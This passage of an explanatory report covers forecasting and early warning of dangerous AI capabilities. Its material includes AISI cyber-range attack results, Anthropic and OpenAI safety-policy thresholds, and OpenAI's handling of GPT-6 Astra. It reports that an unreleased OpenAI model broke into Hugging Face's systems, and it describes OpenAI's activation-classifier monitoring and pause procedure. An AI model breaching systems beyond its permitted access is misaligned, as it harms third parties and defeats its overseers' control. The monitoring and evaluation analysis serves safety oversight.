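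The horizontal axis here is the amount of use, and the model's weights stay the same. A developer can use the forecast to predict whether a finished model will eventually do something it has not done in tests, but not whether further training will give the model a new ability. In the experiments on dangerous substances, the released models had been trained to refuse, so a low elicitation probability often reflected refusal rather than a lack of knowledge.

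### The simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute has recorded a dangerous ability going from partial progress to full success on its simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The 32-step attack described in the first section takes place on a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack's steps fall into nine milestones. Each attempt starts at the beginning, and the agent has to reach every later stage by itself, unlike in the milestone method.

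| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, no full success |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average, 3 full successes in 10 |
| Later version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 full successes in 10 |
| Later version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 full successes in 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | no successes |
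| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 successes in 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 successes in 12 runs |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for the later Mythos version. Each version made only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The result on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, is more informative because the earlier version had never completed it. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, so the gains were not confined to one developer.

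Zero Energy, the subject of the results published on 1 December 2026, is a harder kind of test than The Last Ones, whose designers planted weaknesses for an attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberate route in. The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which also reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

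*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack, and one of the operating system's security features was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more starting access than the institute intended, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into externally facing machines.

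The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a real company. However, the models received only an objective and had to do original security research to reach it. Zorz reports that none of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human assistant could improve these results.

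### Whether partial progress gave notice

On The Last Ones, it gave some. Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the attack about two months before Mythos Preview completed it.

However, the step counts were a poor predictor of when a model would first complete the whole attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, but three of those attempts completed all 32. The other seven averaged only about 18, two more than Opus 4.6, so most of the rise in the average came from the three full successes. A forecaster extending the averages of earlier models would have had no sign that Mythos Preview would complete the attack in three of ten attempts.

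A stalled attempt is also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, an openly available model released in June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI notes that a model can stall because it lacks the technical skill for one step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. If it lacks only that skill, a small improvement might let it complete several more steps. A model that cannot sustain a long plan might stall again soon after getting past the obstacle. Starting the agent from a prepared state just past the obstacle would help distinguish the two, but this test relies on the transport assumption.

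Forecasters had less evidence for Zero Energy. The range was new and the institute reported results for only three models, so there was no series of scores from earlier models to extend. If GPT-5.6 Sol made 12 attempts, as the other models were meant to, and failed them all, its true pass rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which rules out a pass rate below 78 per cent. Even allowing for the small samples, this is a large jump between models from the same developer.

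Another evaluator found smaller differences between two of these models on easier tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent success on individual tasks in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, against 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks about avoiding detection, the scores were 52 and 51 per cent. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets and conditions, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show how much a finding of no success depends on the test. Testing GPT-6 Astra itself could detect the ability only once the model had it.

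The AI Security Institute had some general warning from its easier ranges. After testing Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that more models with similar abilities were likely, and that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models. It then built harder ranges. Yet Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Even the people with the most detailed record of partial progress had thus underestimated how fast models would improve.

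Full success by a leading model can be a warning about the models that follow. AISI estimates that the best openly available models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to prepare, before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards. The estimate is based on two open models, and AISI cautions that it does not show whether open models will match the larger jumps that began in April 2026.

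## How safety policies use early warnings

Several AI companies publish safety policies that name the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the safeguards each capability would require. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed the timing and frequency of tests as a standard part of them. Anthropic and OpenAI used to tie their tests to fixed increases in compute, but neither company's current policy does.

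### Testing requirements

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

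Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for publishing an analysis, but it does not specify when during training Anthropic must test a model or how far below a danger threshold the results must be. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure might make sense for automated research, but it has not set any.

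OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Reaching High therefore serves as an early warning for Critical. OpenAI makes this explicit for AI self-improvement, where it wants to have made significant progress on the investments needed for Critical by the time a model reaches High.

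Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on each model covered by its framework. A score that reaches an "indicative threshold", which is fixed in advance, suggests that the model may have reached a danger level. An internal advisory group can then ask for slower and more thorough tests. OpenAI also tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework does not prescribe a forecasting method.

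OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its obligations under California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no number. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

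| Policy | When tests or reports are due | Alert level | Safety margin | Use of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Report every 3–6 months, plus analyses of significantly more capable models | None set for automated research | No number | Expected acceleration can count towards the automated-research threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Indicative test scores, and High before Critical | No number | Help decide whether to test during development |
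| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Before release, and possibly at other stages | Three risk tiers | "Appropriate", with no number | Estimates of the probability and severity of harm |

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, lists early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds that the developer sets in advance.

### The sixfold buffer

Earlier policies included more numbers. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a promise from OpenAI's first framework (December 2023) to test models at every doubling of effective compute during training. Effective compute counts more efficient training methods as if they were extra compute. OpenAI (2023) also said that one purpose of the framework was to forecast catastrophic risks.

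Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, included a buffer. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. In a review a year later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

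In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced the buffer with informal estimates of what further scaling would do. It still required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. Version 3.4 does not include the fourfold rule.

A buffer of this kind is hard to justify because it requires forecasting what a model with six times the effective compute could do. If an ability appears abruptly, a model just outside the buffer may get the same test score as one far below it. The fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues succeeded at most 4.3 times ahead in training compute, in retrospective tests on ordinary benchmarks.

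### How much warning a developer needs

An alarm only helps when someone checks it. Suppose a developer tests every $I$ weeks, takes $A$ weeks to run and interpret the tests, and needs $S$ weeks to add safeguards. In the worst case, the model reaches the alarm level just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. To have safeguards ready before the dangerous ability arrives, the developer needs

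$$\text{lead time}\ge I+A+S.$$

If tests run every 26 weeks, analysis takes one week and adding safeguards takes four, a warning must come at least 31 weeks ahead. Monthly tests reduce this to nine weeks. Weekly tests would save only three more, because adding safeguards would still take four of the remaining six weeks.

The same reasoning applies to a buffer in effective compute. If the alarm level is a factor $F$ below the danger level and tests take place at every $r$-fold increase, a factor of $F/r$ remains in the worst case. When effective compute grows $g$-fold per year, the time left is

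$$T=\frac{\ln(F/r)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year because compute and efficiency each increase threefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year, since two years of ninefold growth would happen in one.

| Buffer | Test interval | Time left at 9-fold growth per year | Time left at 81-fold growth per year |
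|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 4× | 67 days | 34 days |
| 6× | 2× | 183 days | 91 days |
| 4.3× | 4× | 12 days | 6 days |

With a sixfold buffer, testing twice as often nearly triples the time left. With a 4.3-fold buffer, the longest successful lead in the fine-tuning experiments, testing at every fourfold increase would leave less than two weeks.

These figures describe growth across successive models. Within one training run, compute usually accumulates at a roughly steady rate, so the last 1.5-fold increase in a 90-day run takes 30 days, from day 60 to day 90. If a policy defines its margin in compute, the time that margin provides therefore depends on whether the dangerous ability appears in the current run or in a later model.

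### The warning about Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, show how the company responded to a real alarm. It had been planning for dangerous cyber capabilities for some time. In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was assuming new models could reach the High level. OpenAI later placed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level for cybersecurity.

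On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that recent tests and expert assessments could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. One reason was the possible Critical rating. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

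On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

OpenAI based the September judgement on more evidence and additional tests. Astra may therefore have already had the ability on 7 August, in which case the alarm was closer to detecting an existing ability than predicting a future one. OpenAI could still strengthen its safeguards before release because it controlled the release date and could pause other work.

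The alarm also came before OpenAI had finished its rules for this situation. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

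A late warning is less of a problem if the developer is prepared to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next danger level. The current policy commits it to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic can still pause in other cases, but it argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

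### Leading indicators in official guidance

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from an industry body, recommends broad knowledge benchmarks for this purpose because they may pick up general improvements that specialised tests miss. It also suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token,

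$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L},$$

so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 reduces it from about 7.4 to 6.7. It is a continuous proxy that developers can compute before a model can answer benchmark questions.

A model that predicts biology text better may still be unable to help someone carry out a laboratory procedure. Before using perplexity on that text to set a warning threshold, a developer would need to know how it had related to practical ability in earlier models.

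The Forum also describes relative assessments, which compare a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on relevant benchmarks, the developer may not need more expensive tests. But the Forum warns that a model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while scoring lower on traditional benchmarks. Tests of an early checkpoint may also be uninformative until the developer has fine-tuned it.

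Some indicators in the policies can only confirm a change after it has happened. For the Critical level of AI self-improvement, OpenAI lists a superhuman AI research scientist as a leading indicator. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, AI research would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before that indicator was met.

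In its August statements about Astra, OpenAI based its capability judgement on evaluations and expert opinion, and described internal measures only for monitoring behaviour. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. This monitoring can limit the damage from abilities a model already has, but it does not forecast new ones.

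### Costs, false alarms and internal use

When tests are frequent, an alarm doesn't have to give as much advance warning. A safety margin allows for better elicitation as well as improvements in the model. OpenAI treats any single set of test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users may later find better prompts or tools.

Testing more often can also make the tests less thorough. Anthropic missed its original three-month deadline by three days because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequency over thoroughness. OpenAI avoids part of this trade-off by running light automated tests often and more resource-intensive ones only when needed, but this depends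 on the light tests being sensitive enough to show when the others are needed.

Acting on an alarm also takes compute and interrupts work. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers, and many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. If Astra had turned out to be below the Critical level, some of this extra compute and disruption would have resulted from a false alarm, although the Hugging Face breach justified part of it anyway.

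A rule that treats a threshold as crossed whenever developers cannot rule it out leads to fewer missed dangers but makes false alarms more likely. It becomes less useful as a warning if developers can no longer rule out the threshold for any new model. Anthropic was approaching this situation in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic was not relying only on that judgement, because it had already committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A standing requirement like this works even when the threshold no longer gives a useful warning, but it means extra work for every such model.

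Tests before release also come too late for risks that arise inside the company. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, and until the break-in OpenAI had not monitored all of its training and testing that involved tools. Postponing the release cannot make up for a late warning about these risks, so safeguards have to be in place before the model gains the ability, or at least before anyone runs it with access to tools and networks.

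OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes moving the decision earlier. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. To cover abilities the model might gain during the rest of the run, the developer would need to forecast them as well as test the latest checkpoint.
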